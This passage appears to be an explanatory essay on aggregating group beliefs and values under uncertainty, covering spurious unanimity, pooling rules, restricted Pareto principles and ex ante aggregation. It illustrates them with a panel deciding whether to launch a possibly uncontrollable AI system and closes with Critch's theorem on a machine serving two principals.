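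Someone who has drawn a black ball will say 90%, because the other person has probably drawn black too. Someone who has drawn a white ball will say 10%, because the number is then even only if the other person has also drawn white. Suppose both say 10%. The observer can then work out that both have drawn white, so the number is two and the event is certain, even though both people were right to consider it unlikely.

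Linear pooling averages 10% and 10% to get 10%, and Mongin thinks this example casts doubt on the method. Multiplicative pooling, which is meant for private information, does even worse if the group distinguishes only "even" from "odd". After dividing out the starting probability of 82%, it gives 0.3%. Geometric pooling gives the right answer if the possible worlds specify who drew which colour, because each person rules out the worlds where their own ball is black, and only one world is left. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* makes the same point about a similar example with horses.

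The same problem arises for preferences as for probabilities. Suppose the two people will share a prize if they bet correctly on whether the number is even or odd. Both want to bet on odd, and their reasons don't conflict, since they want the same prize and have the same probabilities. Yet an observer who wants them to win should bet on even.

Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, call this complementary ignorance, where people share a probability only because each lacks evidence another has. In their example, Alice and Bob bet together on a card from a deck with one joker. Alice has secretly learned that the card isn't black, and Bob has secretly learned that it isn't red. Each still gives the joker a probability of only 4%, so both want to bet against it, although their combined information proves that the card is the joker.

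A safety review could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a system is dangerous only if two independent safeguards both fail, and each has a 1% chance of failing. One engineer discovers that the first safeguard has failed, and another discovers that the second has. If neither knows what the other has found, both will report a risk of 1%. A board that sees only their matching figures will think the matter settled, even though both safeguards have failed.

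Defenders of linear pooling might answer that it was meant only for averaging the opinions a group's members held before they received any private information. Mongin and Pivato reply that the line between background knowledge and new information is partly a matter of convention. The opinions that a real group can collect nearly always contain some private evidence.

In the urn example, the problem disappears if the two people hear each other's answers. Each infers that the other has drawn a white ball and switches to 100%. Announcing the new answers changes nothing, and the observer can now safely accept them. In more complicated cases, the revised answers might reveal more information and lead to further revisions. Mongin conjectures that for any number of rounds, there is an example in which the group's members would still agree on a misleading probability. He connects this with Robert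 Aumann's 1976 theorem that people who started with the same probabilities cannot disagree if their current probabilities are common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

Discussion can therefore resolve complementary ignorance, but it may do nothing about spurious unanimity. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* points out that people may hold different beliefs even when they have the same information, and that they can keep their own opinions after learning everyone else's. Differences in values can also persist, since a better traffic forecast for the bridge would not make anyone stop loving the old way of life.

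### Democracy and consent

Mongin denies only that the shared preference of the people in the poor country shows the bridge to be the better option. His claim is about preferences, so it is compatible with the democratic principle, which is about decisions. If the people vote for the bridge, their government may have to respect the result whatever their reasons were. Mongin thinks spurious agreement causes some trouble for democracy as well, but not enough to call it into question.

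Agreement for conflicting reasons can affect the choice of voting rules, for instance. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes two camps, one for and one against a proposed amendment. Both support a two-thirds rule for deciding on it because each believes that more than two-thirds of the voters are on its side, though at least one camp must be wrong.

The philosopher John Broome draws a similar line between democracy and goodness, but his objection to the Pareto principle doesn't depend on people's reasons. In Broome's view, one can go from people's preferences to what should come about, as the democratic principle does, or from what is good for each person to what is good overall. Broome (1991), in *Weighing goods*, calls the Pareto principle "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it goes from people's preferences to what is good overall. If Broome is right, even people who agree for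 identical reasons haven't shown that what they want is good. Mongin doesn't go this far, and thinks a principle about preferences might be defensible if it also took account of people's reasons.

Another defence of unanimity appeals to consent. If everybody wants the bridge and knows why the others want it, nobody seems to have grounds to complain when it is built. Metschl, in *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, notes that people might insist on their unanimous choice even though they know it comes from radically different beliefs and values. It is then unclear what entitles a planner to ignore them.

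*The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring 2005) gives a way to tell when this reply works. Two investors would share the profits of a venture that pays back ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. They have already told each other everything they know.

| | First event | Second event | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Investor 1** | 90% | 10% | 9% |
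| **Investor 2** | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| **Pooled event by event** | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The venture is worth backing only if its chance of success is above 10%, so both investors would turn it down. The pooled probabilities put that chance at 25%, which favours investing. Nehring thinks the investors still have a strong case for refusing, since the money is theirs and neither of them believes the 25%. Imposing that figure on them would be paternalistic, because it would mean telling both to hold beliefs they don't hold. Nehring gives two defences of their choice. The "liberal" defence is that people have a right to make their own mistakes in matters of self-interest. The "pluralist" defence is that rational people can disagree without either being mistaken.

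Nehring then supposes that the two are trustees investing on behalf of a child. Their own preferences now carry no weight, and they have no right to make mistakes with the child's money. Their probabilities matter only as information for reaching the best decision, and the pair may be justified in investing even though each of them judges that they should not. Nehring accepts the odd consequence that either trustee, if solely responsible for the money, would be right to turn the venture down.

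A panel that decides whether to launch a dangerous AI system is much more like the trustees than the investors. By agreeing to launch, A and B consent to a risk for themselves, but nobody has asked most of the people a catastrophe would kill. The argument from consent would be stronger if everyone at risk wanted to launch, but even then it would show only that nobody had grounds for complaint, not that launching was the better option.

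### How finely to divide reasons

Any two people's reasons will differ if one looks closely enough, so Mongin's argument might seem to discredit almost every agreement. Much of politics consists of deals like the one in Isaac Levi's example, recounted by Metschl, in which a Catholic and a communist agree that a national health insurance plan that prohibits abortion is better than no plan.

Mongin is willing to call some of these agreements spurious. In a second version of the bridge story, everyone knows that the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics want only the destruction, and sentimentalists want only the comfort. Each group thinks the effect it likes outweighs the one it dislikes, so everyone supports the bridge. Mongin thinks an observer should not rely on this agreement either.

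The argument is much less persuasive here than in the original story, where people disagree about the facts as well as about values. In this version, the cynics and the sentimentalists are both right about what the bridge will do, and both will get what they expect. In the original story, at least one group will find that it supported the bridge because of a false forecast.

According to Mongin, the theory of rational choice determines what counts as a reason, and therefore where to stop dividing. In expected utility theory, only the probabilities of states and the utilities of outcomes count. But the theory doesn't determine how finely to describe the outcomes. Hild (2001), in *The Instability of Robust Aggregation*, observes that a utility at one level of analysis combines beliefs and utilities at another. For instance, the utility a company's directors assign to owning a factory in Europe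 may depend on how they expect exchange rates to change.

Changing the explanation for the panel's numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose instead that A and B have the same values. Both give human extinction a utility of −101 and a disaster from which humanity recovers a utility of −1. But A thinks a catastrophe would have a 49% chance of causing extinction, and B thinks 1%. Their utilities for catastrophe in general are then −50 and −2, as before. If the panel treats the two kinds of catastrophe as separate outcomes and averages the probabilities, it gets the last column of this table.

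| | A | B | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability of extinction** | 0.49% | 0.30% | 0.395% |
| **Probability of a recoverable disaster** | 0.51% | 29.70% | 15.105% |
| **Probability of the benefit** | 99% | 70% | 84.5% |
| **Expected utility of launching** | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.295 |

When the panel lumped all catastrophes together, its averages gave −3.19 and it did not launch. With the finer description it launches, although neither member has changed their mind. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2003), in *Flipping and ex post aggregation*, call such reversals "flipping" and show that a group that combines beliefs and values separately may keep flipping as its members add more detail. Each member's own preferences stay the same throughout, which Hild sees as a reason to combine the members' overall preferences instead, as the Pareto principle does.

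Flipping is a serious problem for a panel that wants to replace unanimity with averages. It also complicates Mongin's argument, because an apparent conflict of values can turn out to be a conflict of beliefs when people describe the outcomes more carefully. The panel should ask members why they chose their utilities before it concludes that their values conflict. In the original example their values do conflict, because B's −2 reflects the extra weight B gives to people now alive, and a more detailed forecast would not change that weight.

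### Whether A and B agree spuriously

A and B are less sharply divided than the two sides in the bridge story, whom Mongin and Pivato call "twice opposed" because they rank the outcomes in opposite orders and also disagree about which is more likely. A and B rank the three outcomes the same way, and both think the system is more likely to be controllable than not. At one point, Mongin tentatively suggests that unanimity should bind an observer whenever people agree on how they rank the relevant probabilities and utilities. If this test is taken literally, A and B's agreement is genuine and the panel should launch.

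But the rankings A and B share are not enough to justify launching. Someone with B's 30% and A's −50 would have the same rankings but strongly prefer to hold. A wants to launch because A puts the risk at only 1%, which B disputes, and B wants to launch because B rates catastrophe at only −2, which A disputes. A would want to hold if B were right about the risk, as would B if A were right about how bad a catastrophe would be.

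Mongin counts the actual sizes of people's probabilities and utilities among their reasons. By that standard the agreement is spurious, even though A and B differ only in degree. They also rank outcomes differently once the outcomes include gambles. For example, A prefers the status quo to a gamble that has a known 10% risk of catastrophe and otherwise brings the benefit, while B prefers the gamble.

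The panel therefore can't justify launching by pointing out that both members want to. Mongin's argument doesn't justify holding either, because the −3.19 came from averaging, which needs its own defence. The panel most needs a better estimate of the risk. If A and B came to share a probability below about 2%, both would still want to launch, and their beliefs would no longer conflict. If they settled on a probability between 2% and 33%, A would want to hold and B would want to launch, so the panel would have no unanimous preference to respect.

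## Respecting unanimity only when beliefs agree

If A and B's agreement does not justify launching, the panel still needs to know which agreements to follow. One approach keeps a single group probability and a single group utility, as Savage's theory requires, and narrows the Pareto principle so that it no longer covers agreement for conflicting reasons. Theorists disagree about how far to narrow it. Narrowing it further lets the group ignore more of its members' agreements, so their opinions constrain its decisions less.

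### The duel

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) imagine two gentlemen who agree to a duel, although either can back down. Each man values winning at 1, no duel at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each is at least 85% sure he will win. Even at 85%, the duel is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 to each of them, so both prefer to fight.

A man with these utilities will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. The two men's true chances add up to one, so no shared estimate could make both willing. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, not that society should forbid it.

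Their replacement for the Pareto principle applies only to what they call lotteries, which are options whose possible outcomes every member assigns the same probabilities. If all members are indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be indifferent too. The duel would be a lottery if the pistols fired or jammed on the toss of a fair coin. A duel that depends on skill is not a lottery, because the men disagree about who is more skilful. Launching is not a lottery either, because A and B disagree about the chance of catastrophe.

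Gilboa and colleagues proved that a group with its own probability and utility satisfies this restricted Pareto principle exactly when its probability is a linear combination of its members' probabilities and its utility is a linear combination of their utilities. So the panel may average both beliefs and values, which the full ex ante principle forbids.

The theorem's conclusion about utilities is Harsanyi's result, since everyone accepts the chances in a lottery. Its conclusion about beliefs is more surprising, because the principle doesn't cover events on which the members disagree.

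The proof starts with an event that every member gives a probability of 1/2. One bet yields a good outcome if the event happens and a bad one if it doesn't, and a second bet reverses the outcomes. Both bets are lotteries and every member is indifferent between them, so the group must be indifferent too. The group must therefore give the event a probability of 1/2.

Now suppose A gives two events, F and G, a probability of 20% each, and B gives them 60% each, but the group gives F 40% and G 30%. A theorem by Aleksei Lyapunov guarantees another event whose probability is halfway between those of F and "not G" for A, B and the group alike. For A, this is halfway between 20% and 80%, and for B, halfway between 60% and 40%, so both give the event 50%. The group gives it 55%, halfway between 40% and 70%, which contradicts the first step. The group's probability for an event can therefore depend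 only on the members' probabilities for it. The same kind of construction shows that this dependence must be linear.

### What the weights decide

The theorem doesn't fix the weights. It allows one member to have all the weight, and without further conditions it allows negative weights, which would let the panel use any risk and any utility for catastrophe. If no weight is negative, the panel's risk must lie between 1% and 30%, and the highest risk it would accept must lie between about 2% and 33%, so the panel could still either launch or hold.

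The table shows which weights lead to which decision. Both members' utilities run from 0 for catastrophe to 1 for the benefit.

| A's share of the weight on beliefs | Panel's risk | The panel launches if A's share of the weight on values is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 11% |
| 25% | 22.75% | 34% |
| 50% | 15.5% | 57% |
| 75% | 8.25% | 80% |
| 100% | 1% | any share |

The panel launches if A has about as much influence over its values as over its risk estimate. It holds off if its values come mostly from A and its risk estimate comes mostly from B. It held off at first because the original scale, which sets the status quo at 0 and the benefit at 1, in effect gives A 94% of the weight on values.

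### Shared figures with conflicting grounds

The restricted principle still applies in cases of complementary ignorance. Alice and Bob both give the joker a probability of 4%, so bets on it count as lotteries. The group must therefore bet against the joker, as they both would, even though their combined information is enough to be certain that the card is the joker.

The group would get the right answer if it averaged their original opinions and then updated on what each has learned. But Mongin and Pivato note that anyone who can work out what the two have learned can see that the card is the joker without any averaging. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante 2024) adds that a planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the restricted principle already knows enough to pool such information. Here, the planner can tell that the card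 is the joker because Alice gives black a probability of zero and Bob gives red a probability of zero.

People can also agree on a probability for conflicting reasons even when nobody has private information. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, calls an agreement indirectly spurious if the beliefs behind it rest on conflicting beliefs. In Dietrich's example, everyone wants Britain to stay in the European Union because they think leaving would harm the economy. But some think so because they believe the government's advisers correctly predicted harm, while others believe the advisers mistakenly predicted no harm.

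A and B can agree in this way too. In the version of their problem with two kinds of catastrophe, A gives takeover a probability of 0.9% and a controllable system 99%, while B gives them 3% and 70%. They agree on the probability that either there is a takeover, or the system is controllable and a chance device with a known probability of 7.24% comes up. A's probability for this event is 0.9% + 7.2%, and B's is 3.0% + 5.1%. Both sums are 8.1%, although the device's probability is the only input A and B agree on. Under the restricted principle, the panel must still use 8.1%. A linear pool gives that figure, but a geometric pool with equal weights gives 8.9%.

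This counts against geometric pooling only if the group has reason to respect the shared 8.1%. The agreement looks like a coincidence, and a slightly different device would have removed it.

### A group that learns by Bayes' rule

Dietrich restricts the Pareto principle further, to cases where the members assign the same probability to every event. He also requires the group to learn as a rational individual would, using Bayes' rule to update its preferences when all its members learn a fact. This requirement extends external Bayesianity to preferences, for evidence that rules out some worlds.

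Dietrich changes the duel to show how averaging fails this requirement. The second man now doesn't mind dying, so losing is worth 0 to him. In the first of three possible states, the first man is stronger and would win. In the other two, the second man would win, either because he is stronger or because he has a better weapon. The first man gives the three states probabilities of 85%, 5% and 10%, and the second gives them 15%, 15% and 70%.

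A group that averages the two men's utilities values a win for the first man at 0.5 and a win for the second at −2. The duel is worth −0.75 to the group if it averages their probabilities and −0.74 if it pools them geometrically. Either way, the group opposes the duel, although both men want to fight. Then everybody learns that the second man does not have a better weapon.

| After the news | First man wins | Second man wins | Value of the duel |
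|---|---|---|---|
| **First man** | 94% | 6% | 0.67 |
| **Second man** | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| **Group, averaging the men's new probabilities** | 72% | 28% | −0.19 |
| **Group, applying Bayes' rule to its old average** | 83% | 17% | 0.08 |
| **Group, geometric pooling in either order** | 80% | 20% | 0.01 |

The averaging group can't make plans and keep to them. Before the news, it would plan to allow the duel if the second man turned out not to have a better weapon. When it learned that he didn't, it would forbid the duel.

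A and B's panel could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it uses the original scale, on which it accepts a risk of up to 3.7%, and orders a test that a controllable system is five times as likely to pass as an uncontrollable one. By Bayes' rule, a pass would lower the panel's probability from 15.5% to 3.5%, so the panel plans to launch if the system passes. When the system passes, A's probability falls to 0.2% and B's to 7.9%. Their average is 4.0%, which is above the limit, so the panel holds. With geometric pooling, the risk after a pass is 1.3% whether the panel pools before or after updating, and it launches as planned.

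Dietrich proved that, with at least three states, only one family of rules meets both requirements and never makes the group's preferences jump when the members' preferences change only slightly. These rules combine values linearly and beliefs geometrically. The members' weights may depend on their values but not on their beliefs.

The argument about beliefs resembles Russell and colleagues' argument for geometric pooling. The argument about values relies on the fact that learning never changes a utility. Dietrich shows how to get from any set of members' beliefs to any other in four steps, each of which adds or undoes a piece of learning. The group's utilities stay the same at every step, so they can't depend on the members' beliefs. We therefore need to consider only members who share all their beliefs, and for them Harsanyi's theorem gives a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

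Linear-geometric aggregation also handles the joker correctly if the group treats red, black and joker as separate worlds, because any world that Alice or Bob gives zero probability also gets zero probability in the pool. The theorem still holds if the group must respond properly to a fact that only one member has learned, as long as every member's beliefs have some weight.

But the rule doesn't respect the shared 8.1%, and Dietrich expects that no reasonable rule can do everything. A group that learned by Bayes' rule and also obeyed the restricted principle of Gilboa and colleagues would need a pool that was both linear and geometric, and the only such pool copies one member's beliefs.

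Linear pooling is still less sensitive to how finely the worlds are divided, but Dietrich points out that this assumes the members' probabilities don't change. People who become aware of new possibilities usually revise their probabilities for the old ones, which changes the linear pool too.

Switching to geometric pooling doesn't change the panel's decision in the basic example. With equal weights and either pooling rule, the panel holds on the original scale and launches on the scale from 0 to 1. The choice of scale is a judgment about how much each member's values should count, and it matters more here than the choice between pooled probabilities of 6.2% and 15.5%.

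### Combining values without settling the beliefs

The theorems so far use one principle to derive how a group should combine both its members' values and their beliefs. Pivato and Tchouante think this is a mistake. Weighing people's interests is an ethical problem and deciding what to believe is a problem about evidence, so there is no reason to expect one theorem to solve both.

Mongin and Pivato had already separated the two by distinguishing objective uncertainty, on which everyone assigns the same probabilities, from subjective uncertainty, on which people may differ. In the panel's case, uncertainty about the dice is objective and uncertainty about whether the system is controllable is subjective. The group must respect its members' unanimous preferences only between options whose remaining uncertainty is objective. For example, if A and B both prefer one dice gamble to another supposing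 the system is controllable, the panel must share that preference.

If the group follows this principle and respects its members' shared rankings of final outcomes, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs, and it must adopt their shared probabilities for the dice. But its probability that the system is uncontrollable can be unrelated to theirs. It could be 90%, even though neither member's is above 30%. Mongin and Pivato regard this freedom as a possible advantage because it avoids prescribing a wrong answer in cases of complementary ignorance, though it doesn't solve that problem. The group can't defer to its members much more than this. If it also had to respect their unanimous preferences between options that depend only on subjective uncertainty, they would all need to have the same beliefs.

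(Mongin and Pivato also describe a compromise that keeps the full ex ante principle, but it leaves the group without a probability of its own for anything subjective.)

People may not agree exactly on the probability of anything, even the outcome of a die roll. Pivato and Tchouante therefore use what they call almost-objective uncertainty, which goes back to Henri Poincaré's explanation of roulette wheels. Suppose two people disagree about next year's average global temperature. They may give very different probabilities that its first decimal digit is 7. But if their beliefs are spread smoothly over the possible temperatures, both will give a probability very close to 10% that the tenth decimal digit is 7. Their probabilities will be even closer for later digits.

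Their first principle applies only to preferences between options that depend on later and later digits, and only if those preferences eventually stabilize. In the limit, everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes, so Harsanyi's reasoning again gives a weighted sum of utilities. The principle can't constrain the group's beliefs because the members' beliefs have no effect in the limit.

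A second principle, about beliefs, covers pairs of options with the same two possible outcomes, where everyone prefers the same outcome. If all members prefer one of these options, they must all think it makes the better outcome at least as likely, and the principle requires the group to agree. When each member has precise probabilities, the group's probabilities must then be a weighted average of the members'. The principle applies to the joker example, because Alice and Bob want the same prize, and it gives the wrong answer there. But a group can accept the first principle without the second, and then choose a pooling rule by asking how its members came to their opinions.

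Neither principle settles whether the panel should launch. The first doesn't determine the risk, and the second doesn't apply because launching and holding have three possible outcomes between them. The panel still has to estimate the risk and choose the weights on values.

### Equal weights

The theorem of Gilboa and colleagues allows the weights to change whenever anyone's opinion does. In *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism*, Brandl asks how a group's preferences should respond when someone joins the group or changes their mind, and gives a definite answer.

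The central requirement is that if a group is indifferent between two options, a new member's preference should break the tie, but only if the new member and the group agree about the chances of each outcome under both options. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* illustrates the need for this restriction with two experts who disagree about almost everything.

| | Probability of state 1 | Utility of *a* | Utility of *b* | Utility of *c* | Option F: *a* in state 1, *b* in state 2 | Option G: always *c* |
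|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Bill** | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| **Average** | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

A decision-maker who has heard only Ann is indifferent between F and G, and Bill prefers F. If Bill's preference always broke the tie, the decision-maker would have to choose F. But Ann and Bill like F for opposite reasons, and G is far better when judged by the averages.

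A further requirement is that if members change their minds only about redundant options, the group's ranking of the other options must stay the same. An option is redundant if the others include one that every member considers exactly as good. These requirements, together with more familiar ones such as treating all members alike, imply that the group must average its members' probabilities with equal weights and add up their utilities on the scale from 0 to 1. Under this rule, the panel launches, by 0.845 to 0.824.

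This narrow result depends on which outcomes the panel includes in its scale. Suppose it adds an outcome that neither launching nor holding could bring about, such as a cure for ageing without any powerful AI. On the original scale, A values this at 1, the same as the benefit, and B values it at 10. The top of B's scale therefore rises to 10, and after rescaling, B's value for the status quo falls to 0.167 and for the benefit to 0.25. The panel's averages become 0.574 for the status quo and 0.625 for the benefit, so launching is worth only 0.845 × 0.625 = 0.528. The panel therefore decides to hold, although both members still prefer to launch and nobody has learned anything about the system.

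### Weakening unanimity and statewise dominance together

Every repair so far narrows the Pareto principle and keeps the requirement that the group itself be rational. Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, object that this resolves every conflict between the group's rationality and the members' unanimous preferences against the members. They also suggest it is odd to treat Savage's theory as the standard of rationality and then ignore the judgements of people who meet it.

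They weaken both sides. Their principle requires a group to prefer an option only if every member does and the option is also at least as good by the group's own values however the facts turn out. With some standard assumptions, this gives a compromise formula:

*Value of an option = s × (weighted average of the members' expected utilities) + (1 − s) × (the group's own expected utility)*

Here *s* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the group defers to its members. The group always respects unanimity if *s* is 1 and relies only on its own probability and utility if *s* is 0. In between, it treats its own opinion like that of an extra member, so its preferences no longer come from a single belief.

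The original duel is worth 0.10 to each man and −2 to a group that averages their utilities, so the group forbids it unless *s* is above 20/21 (about 95%). Ceron and Vergopoulos compare this with a father who can pay for either a three-year degree for each of his two children or an eight-year course for whichever child does better in the next school test. Each child values only their own years at university and thinks they have a one-third chance of doing better. The eight-year course is therefore worth 8/3 years to each child, so both prefer the three-year degrees.

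Their estimates can't both be right, since one of them will win. An observer who adds up the years would choose the longer course, because it totals eight years rather than six whoever wins. But many people would side with the children and against the duellists. A group can do both if *s* is between 75% and 95%.

The principle alone doesn't determine whether the panel should launch, because launching is worse than holding if the system is uncontrollable. The formula gives an answer once the panel has chosen *s*, the weights and its own probability. With plain averages on the original scale, the members' expected utilities average 0.295 and the panel's own figure is −3.19, so it launches only if *s* is above about 92%. On the scale from 0 to 1, both parts of the formula favour launching, so *s* doesn't affect the decision. Ceron and Vergopoulos don't say how a group should choose *s*, which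 makes it hard to use the formula to settle an actual dispute.

### Two tests for suspect agreement

A group can also examine one agreement at a time, without working out all its preferences. Research on financial markets, where people with different beliefs regularly make deals that both sides want, produced two tests for this.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) contrast two deals in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. In one, Ann and Bill bet a dollar each on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the chance is 2/3 and Bill thinks it is 1/3. In the other, a computer scientist is 90% sure that a start-up will succeed, but doesn't want to risk $1 million of her own money. An investor who puts the chance at 30% provides the million in return for half of the $10 million profit.

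The parties to both deals disagree about probabilities, but only the bet depends on that disagreement. No single probability would make both Ann and Bill want to bet. Both parties to the start-up would want the deal if they shared the scientist's 90%, and also if they shared the investor's 30%. A change therefore passes the no-betting test if everyone it affects wants it and they would all still want it under some single shared belief.

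Gilboa and colleagues proved that such a belief exists exactly when every weighted average of the affected people's utilities goes up in at least one state. The original duel doesn't meet this condition, because with equal weights the average falls from 0 to −2 whoever wins. Launching does meet it, because A and B both gain if the system is controllable, so every weighted average goes up in that state. If A and B held the same estimate of the risk, and it was below about 2%, both would want to launch.

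The shared belief doesn't have to lie between the members' actual beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues argue that if each member may be wrong, they may all be wrong in the same direction. Allowing beliefs outside the members' range also makes the test easy to apply, because once it is clear that all the members want the change, nobody needs to know what they believe.

But it makes the test very lenient towards a choice like the panel's. If there is any state in which everyone gains, a belief that gives that state probability 1 will satisfy the second condition. The test can detect people who hope to win at each other's expense, as the duellists do. A and B, however, hope for the same outcome, and the test doesn't take into account that A would refuse to launch at B's estimate of the risk.

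Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, propose a stricter test. They tell the story of two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who argued about whether a pillow was filled with natural down. Joe was 90% sure that it was, and Bob was 90% sure that it wasn't. They bet $100 and agreed that the winner would pay $50 to replace the pillow, since they had to cut it open to check. Each expected to gain 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $35, but together they were certain to lose $50, whatever the filling was.

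The belief-neutral test is whether one option is better than another under every reasonable belief, which normally means every weighted average of the members' beliefs. The test has two versions, and the pillow bet fails both. The first compares weighted sums of everyone's expected utilities, with weights the planner chooses in advance. Under the second, which needs no such weights, an outcome fails if, under each reasonable belief, some alternative would make someone better off and nobody worse off.

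The test gives no verdict when the answer depends on whose beliefs are right. Suppose Bob had thought that the pillow was probably poisonous, and that getting rid of a poisonous pillow would be worth $100 to the public. The bet would then do good on average if Bob was right and harm if Joe was, so the test would not class it as either good or harmful.

The panel's choice is like the poisonous pillow. At a risk of 1%, both members want to launch. At 30%, B still wants to launch but A does not. The option with the higher total utility also changes within this range. Launching is better below a risk of 3.7% on the original scale, or 17.6% on the scale from 0 to 1, and holding is better above it. On the scale from 0 to 1, launching would be better at every risk from 1% to 30% only if B's values had more than about 89% of the weight.

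| | Would some single belief make everyone agree? | Is it better on balance under every belief in the members' range? |
|---|---|---|
| **Start-up** | yes | yes |
| **Pillow bet** | no | no, it is worse under all of them |
| **Duel** | no | no, it is worse under all of them |
| **Launching** | yes, at any risk below about 2% | no, better under some and worse under others |

The no-betting test implies only that the men's agreement is not a reason to allow the duel. The belief-neutral test, with equal weights, goes further and gives society a reason to prevent it, because the men's combined utility is −4 whoever wins.

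This strong conclusion depends on Brunnermeier and colleagues' strong assumption that the planner knows somebody's beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence, but not whose. A panel on AI risk can rarely be sure of this, since A and B may disagree only because they started from different assumptions. The range of reasonable beliefs may also be too narrow if all the members have made the same mistake. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) follows up this work by examining which belief a planner should select when the members' beliefs may all be misspecified.

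Gilboa and Samuelson, inventors of the no-betting test, argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that it may be too narrow for people who don't have precise probabilities. Plan F also passes the test against plan G, because A and B both prefer F and it is better for both of them if the system is controllable. A panel that averages beliefs and values chooses G, so it can't always follow the test.

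Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler intended their test mainly for deals that people can accept or refuse for themselves. For decisions that someone has to make for everybody at once, such as whether a country should use nuclear power, they point back to the averages of the 2004 theorem. Launching a powerful AI system is a decision of this second kind, since people who object to the risk can't opt out of it.

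## Keeping unanimity and giving up a single group belief

A group can instead keep the full ex ante Pareto principle and give up having a single belief of its own. The simplest way is for each member to calculate the expected utility of each option from their own probabilities and utilities, and for the group to average the results. For A and B, the average for launching is 0.295, so the panel launches. A group that follows this rule never overrules a unanimous preference, because an option that is better for every member also has the higher average.

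### Adding up expected utilities

Economists call this ex ante aggregation, because the group combines judgements that its members made before they knew the facts. In ex post aggregation, the group combines probabilities and utilities separately and then calculates its own expected utility, which is how the panel arrived at −3.19. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that a group can endorse both approaches when everyone knows the chances, but not when people form their own probabilities.

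Ex ante aggregation avoids what Hild and colleagues call flipping, because describing the outcomes in more detail doesn't change any member's expected utility for an option.

The philosopher Isaac Levi suggested a more cautious relative of ex ante aggregation, called robust aggregation. It applies a rule for combining preferences to the actual members and to hypothetical people who each pair one member's probabilities with another's utilities. Hild showed that this method can flip too. Suppose the panel launches only if all four people, real and hypothetical, want to. If it lumps all catastrophes together, it doesn't launch, because the person with B's probability and A's utilities values launching at −14.30. If it treats extinction as a separate outcome, as in the earlier version, A and B have the same utilities, so the hypothetical people are copies of A and B, and all four want to launch.

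The drawback of ex ante aggregation is that it violates statewise dominance. In the earlier pair of bets, A and B have opposite beliefs and want opposite outcomes. A group that counts them equally is indifferent between the bets in each state. But when it doesn't know the state, it values one bet at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, so it strongly prefers the first.

The rule has this effect even when there is no unanimous preference to protect. Suppose A and B favour different charities, and the panel must choose between two arrangements for a donation. The first gives the money to A's charity if the system is controllable and to B's if it is not, and the second does the reverse. The first is worth 0.99 to A and 0.30 to B, an average of 0.645. The second is worth 0.01 to A and 0.70 to B, an average of 0.355. One charity gets the money either way, and the panel chooses the first arrangement over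 B's objection only because A is more certain than B.

Supporters of ex ante aggregation can answer that statewise dominance is a requirement for someone with their own beliefs and values, and the panel no longer claims to have any. But then the panel can't tell anyone what it thinks the risk is, and it can justify its decision only by citing what A and B each think.

### One machine for two principals

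AI researchers have extended ex ante aggregation to decisions made over time. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks how a machine should act for two principals (the people or organisations it serves) who disagree about both facts and values. The main example is two countries that could build a very powerful AI system together. If they can't agree on what it should do, they may race to build separate systems, which would leave each country less time to make its own safe. So Critch looks for terms that both would find attractive.

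The principals have to choose a policy, which is a complete plan for what the machine will do after every possible series of observations. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for the other, when each judges by their own beliefs and values. Critch proved that a machine with a Pareto optimal policy must do two things. It must use each principal's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that principal. It must also shift weight, over time, towards whichever principal better predicted what it has observed:

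*New weight = (old weight × the probability this principal gave to the observation) ÷ (the sum of these products for both principals)*

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) present versions of the same theorem.

The proof begins with the fact that the machine can choose between policies at random before it starts. The pairs of expected utilities it can offer the principals therefore form a convex set. The Pareto optimal pairs lie on the outer edge of this set, so each maximises some weighted sum of the two expected utilities.

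We can now imagine that a secret flip of a biased coin decided whose beliefs and utilities are correct, the first principal's if it landed heads and the second's if it landed tails. If the probability of heads equals the first principal's weight, a policy's expected utility in this problem equals the weighted sum. A single rational agent facing the problem would update its probability of heads by Bayes' rule, which gives the formula above.

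Critch illustrates the theorem with a robot that must divide a cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

| | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Total utility, whatever the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Half each** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **All to Alice if red, all to Bob if green** | 27 | 27 | 30 |

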